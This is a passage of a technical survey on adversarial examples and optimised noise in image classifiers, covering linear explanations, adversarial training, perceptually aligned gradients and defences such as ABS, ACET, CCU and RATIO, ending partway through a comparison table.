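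Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the original score w·x also grows with n. If the score and the change to it grow at the same rate, extra pixels do not make an image relatively easier to alter. They trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then at 200 × 200, which has over 50 times as many pixels. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they had to move each image a distance of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. Both distances amount to a change of about 0.16 per pixel.

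This objection is weaker for noise. A digit's score grows in proportion to n because its pixels match the pattern of the weights. In static, most contributions cancel if the positive and negative weights balance, so the score typically grows only with the square root of n. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that small changes can alter a linear classifier's label when |w·x| is much smaller than the length of w. Random high-dimensional inputs usually meet this condition. But changing the label is easier than reaching 90% confidence, which also depends on how large the weights are.

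A linear classifier with two classes gives a class its highest score when every pixel with a positive weight is 1 and every pixel with a negative weight is 0. This is a valid image for any number of pixels, and the classifier is at least as confident about it as about any photograph. Whether the image looks like noise depends on the weights.

Linearity makes it easy to raise a classifier's confidence, but it does not by itself make the resulting image unrecognisable. Tanay and Griffin illustrate this with 100 × 100 images that have random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. Raising its score for "white" turns the right half white, which produces a real member of the class.

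Their own explanation is that real images vary in only some directions, and a classifier's boundary can tilt along the others without affecting its accuracy. For instance, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. If a classifier had large weights that alternated in sign from one pixel to the next, the effects of those weights would mostly cancel on photographs but add up on noise optimised to match the weights. In their experiments, adversarial examples were most severe with little regularisation, meaning weak restrictions on the weights.

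*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) disputes that this is mainly overfitting. Its experiments suggest that adversarial changes contain patterns that people do not recognise but that help to predict the class of new images. The paper also treats linearity as an incomplete explanation, because less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The experiments used altered photographs, so they don't show how much of the confidence on optimised noise comes from such patterns.

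*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly by counting how often a network switches from one affine piece to another along a line. Lines in the direction of the gradient's sign crossed significantly more pieces than lines in a random direction, which the paper treats as a refutation of the linear explanation. The result rules out that a photograph and its adversarial version share a single affine piece. But a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight, so the count alone does not show that small changes fail to add up.

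### Confidence on raw noise

Hein and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers are not always confident about noise, although these explanations might suggest they should be. The last column below shows the share of noise images that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of real test images.

| Training data | Mean confidence, test images | Mean confidence, raw noise | Noise above the threshold |
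|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 92.8% |

All four classifiers were less confident about noise on average, but only the MNIST classifier separated it cleanly from real images. Hein and colleagues had blurred their noise, which may have made it harder to reject because blurring creates smooth patches somewhat like those in photographs.

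In an appendix to the JEM paper, Grathwohl and colleagues tested how well a classifier's confidence separates uniform noise from CIFAR-10 test images. The AUROC was 0.97 for their baseline, a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.41 for JEM. The baseline's AUROC was much lower for photographs of celebrities' faces, at 0.62. But in the paper's test with optimised noise, the baseline labelled unstructured images as cars with more than 90% confidence.

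*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason for low confidence on raw noise. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards the overall class frequencies, which are 10% each for ten equally common classes. The pattern appeared across eight image and text datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers.

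Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers of the network. The activations from unfamiliar inputs match these layers' weights poorly, so the signal shrinks as it passes through. The output then depends mostly on the network's constant terms, which tend to give roughly the class frequencies. This is compatible with the ReLU theorem, which concerns inputs scaled up without limit. Kang and colleagues also report that adversarial inputs do not follow this pattern. Gradient ascent probably restores the signal that raw noise lacks, because it changes the pixels in the ways the weights respond to.

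The magnitude of the inputs may also explain some of the high confidence that Goodfellow and colleagues found on Gaussian noise. Their noise images were typically a straight-line distance of 28 from the origin, compared with about 16 for uniform noise of the same dimensions. Even a shallow linear classifier assigned more than 50% confidence to some class on 59.8% of these images.

Newer ImageNet classifiers can reject raw noise well. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a ViT and two versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on two kinds of synthetic noise. With the threshold set to accept 95% of real photographs, the three classifiers accepted between 0% and 2.2% of the noise images.

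The gap between noise and photographs is smaller for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. Salvatore and colleagues reported in 2026 that white noise had a similarity of about 0.25 to short prompts such as "an image of a cat", while matching photographs scored about 0.3. CLIP converts these scores into probabilities by comparing them across descriptions, so noise that scored 0.25 for every class would get equal probabilities. Gradient ascent raised the similarity between noise images and the chosen prompt to at least 0.6, about twice the typical score of a matching photograph.

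## What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training defends a classifier by training it on altered copies of its training images. Each copy keeps the correct label but contains the small change that most damages the classifier's answer. The method is meant to stop minimal adversarial examples and never uses images that are far from real ones. In 2018, two research groups found that adversarially trained classifiers still labelled near-noise with high confidence. A year later, another group used the same kind of training to build classifiers that turn blurry random images into recognisable pictures.

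### The attack and the update

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, and S for the set of changes that an attacker may make. The inner part is an attack, which looks for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the attacked images. Each round of training has three steps:

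1. Add a small random change to each image in a batch.
2. Move each image several steps in the direction that raises its loss, using x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L)). The projection Π brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their original labels.

For MNIST, the attack took 40 steps of 0.01 and could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. For CIFAR-10, it took 7 or 10 steps of 2/255, with a limit of 8/255. Every attack step requires another gradient computation, so adversarial training is several times slower than ordinary training.

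Adversarial training depends on an attack that comes close to the worst allowed change. To check that theirs did, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses for a given image were very similar, with no extreme outliers. A much worse change could still exist, but gradient attacks seem unlikely to find it.

### Two ways to limit the changes

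Researchers mostly measure the size of a change with one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and its usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. A common L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change one value by 0.5 or every value by about 0.009, or 2.3 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

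Resistance under one norm does not guarantee resistance under another. Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each MNIST test digit and recorded the smallest change that altered its label. Mądry and colleagues had trained their network with an L∞ limit of 0.3.

| Median smallest change | Ordinary network | Mądry and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| L2 norm | 1.1 | 1.4 |
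| Number of pixels | 9 | 4 |

The defended network was much more resistant under the L∞ norm, but only slightly more resistant under the L2 norm. It was easier to fool than the ordinary network when the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount.

### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, but it lists a lower accuracy if another attack produces one.

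| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best classifier was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Another classifier had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a different attack reduced its score to 73.10%. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the 98 robust models on this leaderboard all date from 2018 to 2024, so it may be missing stronger ones. On ImageNet, where perturbations are usually limited to 4/255, the record in 2024 was 59.64%.

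A perfect score may be impossible because some attacks stay within the limit but change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), which reported the CIFAR-10 record, estimates that human accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90%.

Even when a classifier has high robust accuracy, a search starting from noise can find images it labels with high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues, for instance, reached 90% confidence on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers for almost every class they tried.

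### How training near photographs could affect noise

Adversarial training uses only images that are close to real ones and far from noise images. But the network processes photographs and noise images with the same weights, so training on photographs can change how it responds to noise images.

In a linear classifier, the effect carries over completely to noise images. Suppose the lead of one class over another is a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values. The worst change within an L∞ limit of ε lowers this lead by ε · Σ|w_i|, so adversarial training favours weights with a small Σ|w_i|. A search that starts from noise and shifts each pixel value by s can raise the lead by at most s · Σ|w_i|. If training halves Σ|w_i|, the search must change the noise twice as much for the same gain. A deep network's gradient varies between images, so its response could be flat near photographs and steep elsewhere.

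Adversarial training can also change which features a classifier uses. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues demonstrate this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), using artificial data labelled +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label most of the time (for example, 95%). Many weak features are random, but each is very slightly correlated with the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.04 in the direction of the label. One alone indicates the correct label only about 52% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is correct more than 99.99% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore gains accuracy by relying on the weak features. But an attacker who shifts each one by 0.08 reverses their means, and the average is then almost always wrong. A linear classifier adversarially trained on such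 data uses the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that its accuracy is 95%, with or without an attack, as long as the attacker can change each feature by less than 1.

Gradient ascent on the ordinary classifier would slightly shift thousands of weak features, which might look like static in an image. On the adversarially trained classifier, it would change the strong feature. If people also use that feature to recognise the class, they would be able to recognise it in the resulting image.

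### The 2018 tests on noise

In Schott and colleagues' noise test, the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues labelled images as a 1 with at least 90% confidence, although the images were not recognisable as any digit.

Galloway and colleagues ran 100 steps of gradient ascent from Gaussian noise on four defended networks from Mądry and colleagues, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. For every class, they produced an image that the network classified with 100% confidence, as they had for the undefended networks. Most of these images looked like noise, though a 3, a 4 and a 7 were almost identifiable for one of the MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, the "ship" images had more blue pixels near the corners, where photographs of ships often show water.

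The MNIST networks had probably learned a shortcut, which was to threshold each pixel. Galloway and colleagues found that all but three of the 32 filters in the first layer were close to zero, and that each of the three had only one non-zero weight. The layer therefore just rescaled each pixel and applied a threshold. Nearly all pixels in MNIST are close to black or white, so thresholding can remove a change of 0.3 even if the network has learned nothing about what digits look like. Schott and colleagues found that an ordinary network that first rounded every pixel to black or white had the same median L∞ resistance, 0.34, as the adversarially trained one. The shortcut would be much less useful on colour photographs, which contain many intermediate values.

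Galloway and colleagues wanted engineers to restrict the network instead of training it on attacked images. They trained small networks with three convolutional layers, using either weight decay or one-bit weights, and then repeated the 100-step search from noise.

| Data | Training | Confidence in the example images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One-bit weights | 45.6–78.0% |
| MNIST | Strong weight decay | 35.2–52.2% |
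| CIFAR-10 | Weight decay and adversarial training | 28.6–53.6% |

The MNIST images had plausible pen strokes, and Galloway and colleagues considered the CIFAR-10 images far more convincing than those from Mądry and colleagues' networks. But Galloway and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also had adversarial training, with a stated limit of 0.3, so the result doesn't show that weight decay can replace adversarial training. It may show that the two work well together.

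The low confidence may also be partly an effect of scale, because weight decay tends to shrink the differences between logits.

Strong regularisation also reduced accuracy. The small CIFAR-10 network classified only 56% of test photographs correctly, and about 40% under attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. When Galloway and colleagues retrained Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network with 10 to 100 times as much weight decay, its accuracy did not exceed 30%.

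Two simpler experiments support their view that the form of the network matters. In the first, they trained networks to separate two concentric circles, with two opposite quarters missing from the training data. The boundary of a full-precision network flattened in the missing quarters, while that of a network with one-bit weights stayed round. In the second, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish 3s from 7s and attacked them with a single gradient step. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of a full-precision classifier under attack only from 81.1% to 82.3%, and lowered that of a classifier with three-bit weights from 73.8% to 18.8%.

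### Generating pictures with a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues generated images by gradient ascent on adversarially trained classifiers in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They used the standard ResNet-50 architecture and limited the L2 norm of the training perturbations to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet.

To generate a picture of a dog, for example, they first calculated the average of the dog photographs and how pixel values vary together across them. They then drew a random image from a normal distribution with that average and covariance, which gives a blurry image with roughly the colours and layout of a dog photograph. They changed this image in 60 gradient steps to lower the classifier's loss for "dog", keeping it within an L2 distance of 30 from the starting image for CIFAR-10 or 40 for ImageNet.

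Santurkar and colleagues generated diverse, recognisable images and displayed randomly selected examples rather than the best ones. Their ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, so a classifier can produce recognisable pictures without being especially good at classifying images.

Two automatic measures of picture quality gave opposite rankings. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently and they cover many classes. On ImageNet, the robust classifier scored 259 and BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, scored 233. But on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and where lower is better, the robust classifier scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. Part of the high Inception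 Score may therefore come from patterns that raise a classifier's confidence without making the picture more realistic.

Recognisable pictures do not require adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, obtained similar results with randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input:

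f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

A classifier that averages over noisy copies of an image responds less to fine patterns that matter only at one exact input. Kaur and colleagues trained the underlying ImageNet network on images with added Gaussian noise and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies. When the noise level σ was large, the search tended to produce one coherent object, while a small σ scattered features of the class across the image. The pictures often lacked overall coherence, and one of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. The same kind of search on an ordinary network only made the original photograph look grainy.

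*MAGIC* (2022) reports that gradients become more structured as the perturbation limit in adversarial training increases. However, a classifier trained with a low limit can generate images while keeping high accuracy.

Engineers still use adversarial training to get better gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier whose gradients correct the intermediate steps of an image generator, and includes adversarial training to keep those gradients stable and meaningful.

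### Why the results differ

The failures of 2018 and the successes of 2019 came from quite different experiments.

| Study | Defence | Data | Starting image | Extent of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues | L∞ training | MNIST | Noise | Until 90% confidence |
| Galloway and colleagues, tests of existing defences | L∞ training | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 100 steps of 0.01 |
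| Tsipras and colleagues | L∞ or L2 training | MNIST, CIFAR-10, part of ImageNet | Test images | Far beyond the training limit |
| Santurkar and colleagues | L2 training | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Random image with the statistics of the class | L2 distance of 30 or 40 |
| Kaur and colleagues | Randomised smoothing | ImageNet | Photographs, or random images with the statistics of the class | L2 distance of 40 for photographs |

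The choice of norm probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Tsipras and colleagues trained classifiers with each norm and followed the gradient a long way from real test images. In both cases, the altered images often looked like members of another class. The L∞ norm may still make shortcuts more likely. When Santurkar and colleagues trained an L∞-robust classifier on just horses and zebras, it seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and their attempt to turn zebras into horses failed.

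The starting image matters especially on ImageNet. At the resolution Santurkar and colleagues used, an image has 150,528 values, so an L2 distance of 40 allows an average change of only about 0.1 per value. Uniform noise is typically at least 112 away from any photograph at this resolution. A search from uniform noise with the same limit would therefore leave most of the static in the image, however good the classifier's gradients were. The blurry starting image has no static and already has plausible colours, so the search mainly has to add detail.

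On CIFAR-10, the L2 limit of 30 is less restrictive. The L2 distance from uniform noise is typically about 16 to a solid mid-grey image and 32 to an image with only pure black and white values, and most photographs fall in between. A search that starts from noise could in principle reach a photograph, but these experiments did not test whether it would.

Schott and colleagues stopped their search once confidence reached 90%, which can happen before recognisable features develop. Santurkar and colleagues ran all 60 steps regardless of confidence. Galloway and colleagues' search is harder to compare because they used a 0-to-255 pixel scale for CIFAR-10.

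Some of these studies isolated a single factor. Tsipras and colleagues compared the two norms using the same test images and distance, and Kaur and colleagues compared an ordinary, an adversarially trained and a smoothed network, all at a distance of 40. But none tested the effect of the starting image by searching from both pure noise and class-based random images on the same classifier. A useful experiment would do this for L2-trained and L∞-trained classifiers, with equally long searches.

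### Why the gradients look meaningful

Tsipras and colleagues were the first to report that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look meaningful to people. They displayed the loss gradient as a picture in which each pixel shows how strongly the loss depends on that part of the image. The gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. Researchers now call gradients that look meaningful in this way "perceptually aligned gradients".

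Tsipras and colleagues attribute this to invariance. Adversarial training makes a network's output insensitive to changes too small to matter to people, so the changes that still affect the output are more likely to be ones people notice.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a more precise account. It models realistic images as a curved surface, or manifold, that occupies only a thin part of the space of all possible images. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slight change in an animal's pose, stay on this surface, but most, such as added static, leave it. The paper calls a classifier off-manifold robust if changes that leave the surface affect its output much less than changes along it.

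They prove that, for very small changes, this property is equivalent to having gradients that lie along the surface. Let f be the classifier's score for a class and u a random change with variance σ² in each pixel value. Let u_off and ∇_off f be the parts of the change and of the gradient that point away from the surface. Then

E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≈ σ² ‖∇f‖²

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] ≈ σ² ‖∇_off f‖².

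Dividing the second line by the first gives ‖∇_off f‖² / ‖∇f‖², the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. This is also the share of the classifier's sensitivity that comes from leaving the surface. If CIFAR-10 photographs could vary in only 50 of the 3,072 possible directions, a gradient in a random direction would have more than 98% of its squared length pointing off the surface, and following it would mostly add static.

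Adversarial training treats both kinds of change alike, so it is not obvious why it should produce this property. Srinivas and colleagues give an argument based on a simpler method, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient to the ordinary loss. The classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell cats from dogs, so reducing that part of the gradient eventually harms its accuracy. It does not need the off-surface part to classify real images, so training can reduce that part with little loss of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof for deep networks.

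To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using methods including gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and L2 adversarial training. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which directions lie along the surface. They then made random changes of equal size along the surface and off it. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to changes off the surface. As robust training became stronger, this sensitivity fell steadily, while sensitivity along the surface at first stayed about the same.

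Srinivas and colleagues also measured how meaningful the gradients were by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that can estimate which changes would make an image more probable. The gradients became more similar to this output as off-manifold robustness increased, according to a standard measure of visual similarity. The diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier, whose gradients nobody can compute for real photographs.

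Some realistic features are irrelevant to the label. In a task with cats and dogs, for example, the background may be uninformative, and an ideal classifier would ignore it. Srinivas and colleagues tested whether networks ignore such features by adding the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distraction. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

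This account fits searches that start from photographs better than searches that start from static. The theorem applies to very small changes to an image on the surface, and the experiments measured sensitivity around real images. Static is far from the surface, so the theorem does not determine where the gradient points there. Even if a network has meaningful gradients around every photograph, a path from static could reach high confidence without passing near a realistic image.

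In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the visual similarity peaked at an intermediate strength of adversarial training. At higher strengths, the networks became less sensitive to changes along the surface too, including those that distinguish one class from another. Their accuracy dropped sharply, and their gradients became less meaningful again.

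## Classifiers designed to withhold confidence from noise

A classifier resists distal adversarials if its confidence stays low however an attack alters the noise. Some researchers have built a model of each class into the classifier, so that an image unlike any class gets a low score for every class. Others have kept an ordinary network and trained it to assign equal probabilities to all classes on noise, including noise that an attack has optimised.

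### Analysis by Synthesis

Schott and colleagues designed ABS for MNIST digits. It contains ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. A variational autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, here eight numbers, and the decoder draws an image from that code. Each autoencoder is trained only on its own digit, so the decoder for 3s learns to draw 3s.

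To classify an image, ABS looks for the code that best explains it under each digit. The encoders could supply these codes immediately, but they are ordinary neural networks that an attacker could fool, so ABS uses them only in training. At test time, it tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score for digit y is

ℓ_y(x) = max_z [ C − R(z) − ‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) ].

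Here G_y(z) is the image the decoder produces from code z, and C and σ are constants. The penalty R(z) grows as the code moves away from zero, because training gathers the codes of real digits around zero. The score falls with the squared distance between the image and the best match the decoder can produce, so an image can score well only if it resembles something the decoder can produce.

### The offset in the softmax

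Low scores for every digit do not by themselves produce low confidence, because softmax only compares the scores with one another. ABS therefore turns each score into a likelihood term, q_y = exp(αℓ_y), where α is a scaling factor, and adds a constant offset η to every term:

p(y|x) = (q_y + η) / Σ_k (q_k + η).

Suppose that a noise image has a likelihood term of 10⁻⁶ for the digit 1 and 10⁻⁹ for each of the nine other digits. All ten digits explain it terribly, but 1 does so a thousand times better than the rest. Without the offset, the confidence in 1 is

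10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 9 × 10⁻⁹) = 99.1%.

With η = 10⁻³, it is

(10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³) / (10⁻⁶ + 9 × 10⁻⁹ + 10 × 10⁻³) = 10.0%.

The offset has little effect on an image that fits one digit well. If the term for the digit 1 equaled 1 and the others were negligible, the confidence would still be 99.1% with the same η. ABS uses a smaller offset, η = 0.000039, which would give the noise image a confidence of 10.2%.

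### What a high confidence implies

The formula also shows how well an image must fit a digit to reach 90% confidence. If the nine rival terms are negligible, the condition is

(q + η) / (q + 10η) ≥ 0.9,

which simplifies to q ≥ 80η. If the rival terms add up to r, the condition becomes q ≥ 80η + 9r, so 80η is the least that any image needs. With the values of η and α in ABS, the decoder must have found a code z for which

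‖G_y(z) − x‖² ≤ 2σ² (C − R(z) + 0.013).

Any image classified as a digit with 90% confidence therefore lies within a limited distance of an image that the decoder for that digit can generate. This holds even if the search misses the best code, because a worse code can only lower the likelihood term.

About half of the clean test digits also fall below the threshold, because η sets their median confidence at 0.9.

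The guarantee depends on the decoder. If the decoder turned some code near zero into a meaningless scribble, ABS could give that scribble high confidence without violating the inequality. But such failures are much easier to look for, because an attacker would mainly have to search eight numbers per digit instead of 784 pixel values.

### Why the offset did not help ordinary networks

Schott and colleagues added the same offset to ordinary convolutional networks and found no improvement on unrecognisable images. For their ordinary MNIST network, a median confidence of 0.9 required η = 143,900. If the other classes' exponentiated logits are negligible, an image then needs a logit of about 16.3 (an exponentiated logit of about 11.5 million) to reach 90% confidence.

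Real digits often reach such a logit, and optimised noise apparently can too. In ABS, the likelihood term is large only when the image is close to a drawing. An ordinary network has no comparable constraint, so the offset raises the score the attacker needs without requiring the image to look like a digit.

### Results and limits of ABS

In the MNIST noise test, Schott and colleagues found that ABS, unlike the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one, did not give high confidence to images far from the training data. ABS classified 99.0% of clean test digits correctly, about as many as the ordinary network. It also resisted small changes to real digits fairly well. The median straight-line distance needed to change a label was 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the adversarially trained network. However, ABS was weaker when the attacker could change every pixel slightly.

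The offset η may have given ABS an advantage in the noise test, in addition to the lack of direct gradients. Far from every digit, the likelihood terms are so small compared with η that the confidence is almost exactly 10%, so a search that tries to raise the confidence has almost no gradient to follow. An attacker could instead raise the score ℓ_y, which still changes with the image there.

One of Schott and colleagues' own attacks similarly moves an image, in repeated steps, 1% of the way towards the best drawing for another digit. They used it on real digits, but if started from static, it would tend to produce the decoder's drawing, which should be a recognisable digit if the decoder has learned well.

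ABS is hard to extend beyond MNIST. It needs a separate autoencoder and search for each class, so it takes more computation as the number of classes grows. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of test photographs correctly.

### Training on optimised noise

Hein and colleagues kept ordinary network architectures and changed the training instead. Their simpler method, confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), is the noise training that failed on optimised CIFAR-10 noise. Their stronger method, adversarial confidence-enhancing training (ACET), optimises each noise image before training the network to be unsure about it. The loss is

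(1/N) Σ_i −log p(y_i|x_i) + λ E_Z [ max_(‖u−Z‖∞ ≤ 0.3) max_k log p(k|u) ].

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on labelled images. In the second, Z is a noise image, u is any image whose pixel values are all within 0.3 of those in Z, and k is the class with the highest confidence. The training attack searches for the u with the highest confidence in 40 gradient steps, and the weight update then lowers that confidence. The second term is smallest when all classes have equal probability. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1, so each batch had equal numbers of real and noise images.

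They then tested the classifiers with a 200-step attack within the same limit of 0.3.

| Training data | ACET confidence, raw noise | CEDA confidence, optimised noise | ACET confidence, optimised noise | ACET AUROC, optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | 0.100 | 0.946 | 0.101 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.100 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.010 | 0.985 | 0.013 | 0.998 |

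ACET kept confidence close to the minimum on three of the four datasets, and still separated optimised noise from digits well on MNIST. Test error differed from the baseline by less than half a percentage point on every dataset.

ACET offers no mathematical guarantee, because its training attack only approximates the worst image and covers only one kind of noise. When Hein and colleagues repeated their test with scaled and clipped uniform noise, the CIFAR-10 classifier gave more than 95% confidence to 3.4% of the images, but the SVHN classifier did so for 50.2%. On unfamiliar photographs, the CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence fell from 0.800 to 0.263 for house numbers but stayed at 0.764 for CIFAR-100 images.

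### A bound on confidence around noise

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, added a mathematical limit on confidence. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), combines a network with two estimates of probability density. One, p_in(x), estimates how common an image is among those from the classification task, and the other, p_out(x), how common it is among unrelated images. The combined classifier is

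p(y|x) = [ q(y|x) p_in(x) + (λ/K) p_out(x) ] / [ p_in(x) + λ p_out(x) ],

where q(y|x) is the network's ordinary softmax probability, K is the number of classes and λ is the assumed ratio of unrelated images to task images. If p_in is much larger than p_out, the result is close to the network's own answer. If it is much smaller, every class gets a probability of about 1/K.

This has the same form as the offset softmax in ABS, but replaces the constant η with λp_out(x)/K, which varies with the image. With ten classes, confidence can reach 90% only if p_in(x) is at least eight times λp_out(x), however confident the network is.

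Training minimises

−(1/N) Σ_i [ log p(y_i|x_i) + log p(x_i) ] − (λ/M) Σ_j [ (1/K) Σ_k log p(k|z_j) + log p(z_j) ],

where the x_i are N labelled task images, the z_j are M unrelated images, and p(x) is the combined density. The loss rewards correct labels on task images, equal probabilities on unrelated ones, and density estimates that fit both sets. Meinke and Hein took the unrelated images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web.

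Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps. Meinke and Hein force every bump in p_out to be at least twice as wide as the widest bump in p_in, so p_in fades faster with distance. If two bumps have the same centre and height but widths of 1 and 2, the narrow one is about 700,000 times lower at a distance of 6 from the centre. The classifier's confidence must therefore approach 1/K far from the training data, even if it contains a ReLU network whose own confidence approaches 100% there.

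The mixtures also limit the confidence throughout a ball of radius R around a noise image x₀. Every image in the ball is at least d − R from a bump whose centre is at distance d from x₀, and at most d + R from it. Using the smaller distance for p_in and the larger for p_out gives an upper bound b on p_in/p_out anywhere in the ball. The confidence then satisfies

p(y|x) ≤ (1/K) · (1 + Kb/λ) / (1 + b/λ).

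With ten classes and λ = 1, no image in the ball can get more than 11% confidence if b is at most about 0.011. No attack can break this bound, because it follows from the formula and does not depend on a search.

Meinke and Hein measured distance with a metric that adjusts for how training images vary, so that a change typical of photographs counts as smaller than an unusual one. For each dataset, they took 200 uniform noise images and found the largest ball around each image within which CCU's confidence could not exceed 1.1/K. They attacked several classifiers inside these balls, using 500 steps and 50 random restarts. The table shows the share of noise images for which the attack raised the classifier's confidence above its median on real test images. Outlier exposure trains on unrelated photographs without optimising them first.

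| Training data | Baseline | Outlier exposure | ACET, trained on photographs | ACET, trained on noise | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN | 100% | 100% | 3.0% | 95.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 96.5% | 0% |

The version of ACET trained on uniform noise failed this test on three datasets, although it might seem the best prepared for it. Its training attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.3, but the balls included many images beyond that limit. Meinke and Hein attribute the failure to the small overlap between the two regions. ACET's low confidence on optimised noise in the earlier test therefore depended on the search staying within the region covered in training.

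CCU had a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.6% for the baseline. It also gave less than 11% confidence to 529 of the 10,000 test photographs, so it sometimes withheld confidence from images it should have recognised.

The balls contained no training or test images, but they did not cover the whole image cube. Outside them, an image can get 90% confidence if it scores as typical enough of the task under the mixtures and the network assigns it to a class. Because a mixture of 100 bumps is a crude model of photographs, a search of the whole cube might find an unrecognisable image that meets both conditions.

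### Adding adversarial training on real images

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combined ACET with ordinary adversarial training. Their method, RATIO, minimises

E_(x,y) [ max_(‖u−x‖₂ ≤ ε_i) L(y, u) ] + λ E_z [ max_(‖u−z‖₂ ≤ ε_o) L(uniform, u) ].

The first term is adversarial training on real images. The second applies adversarial attacks to unrelated images z and trains the network to give every class equal probability on them. L(uniform, u) is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the network's output. For CIFAR-10, the L2 limit on the perturbation was ε_o = 1 for unrelated images and ε_i = 0.25 or 0.5 for real ones. The unrelated images were again tiny web pictures, so the classifier had not seen uniform noise before testing.

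The next table compares classifiers on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy under attacks with an L2 limit of 0.5. AUROC measures how well confidence separates test photographs from uniform noise, before and after an attack that can move the noise up to an L2 distance of 1. RATIO here uses ε_i = 0.25, while the adversarially trained network used a limit of 0.5.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, raw noise | AUROC, optimised noise |
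|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.2% | 0% | 0.950 | 0.094 |
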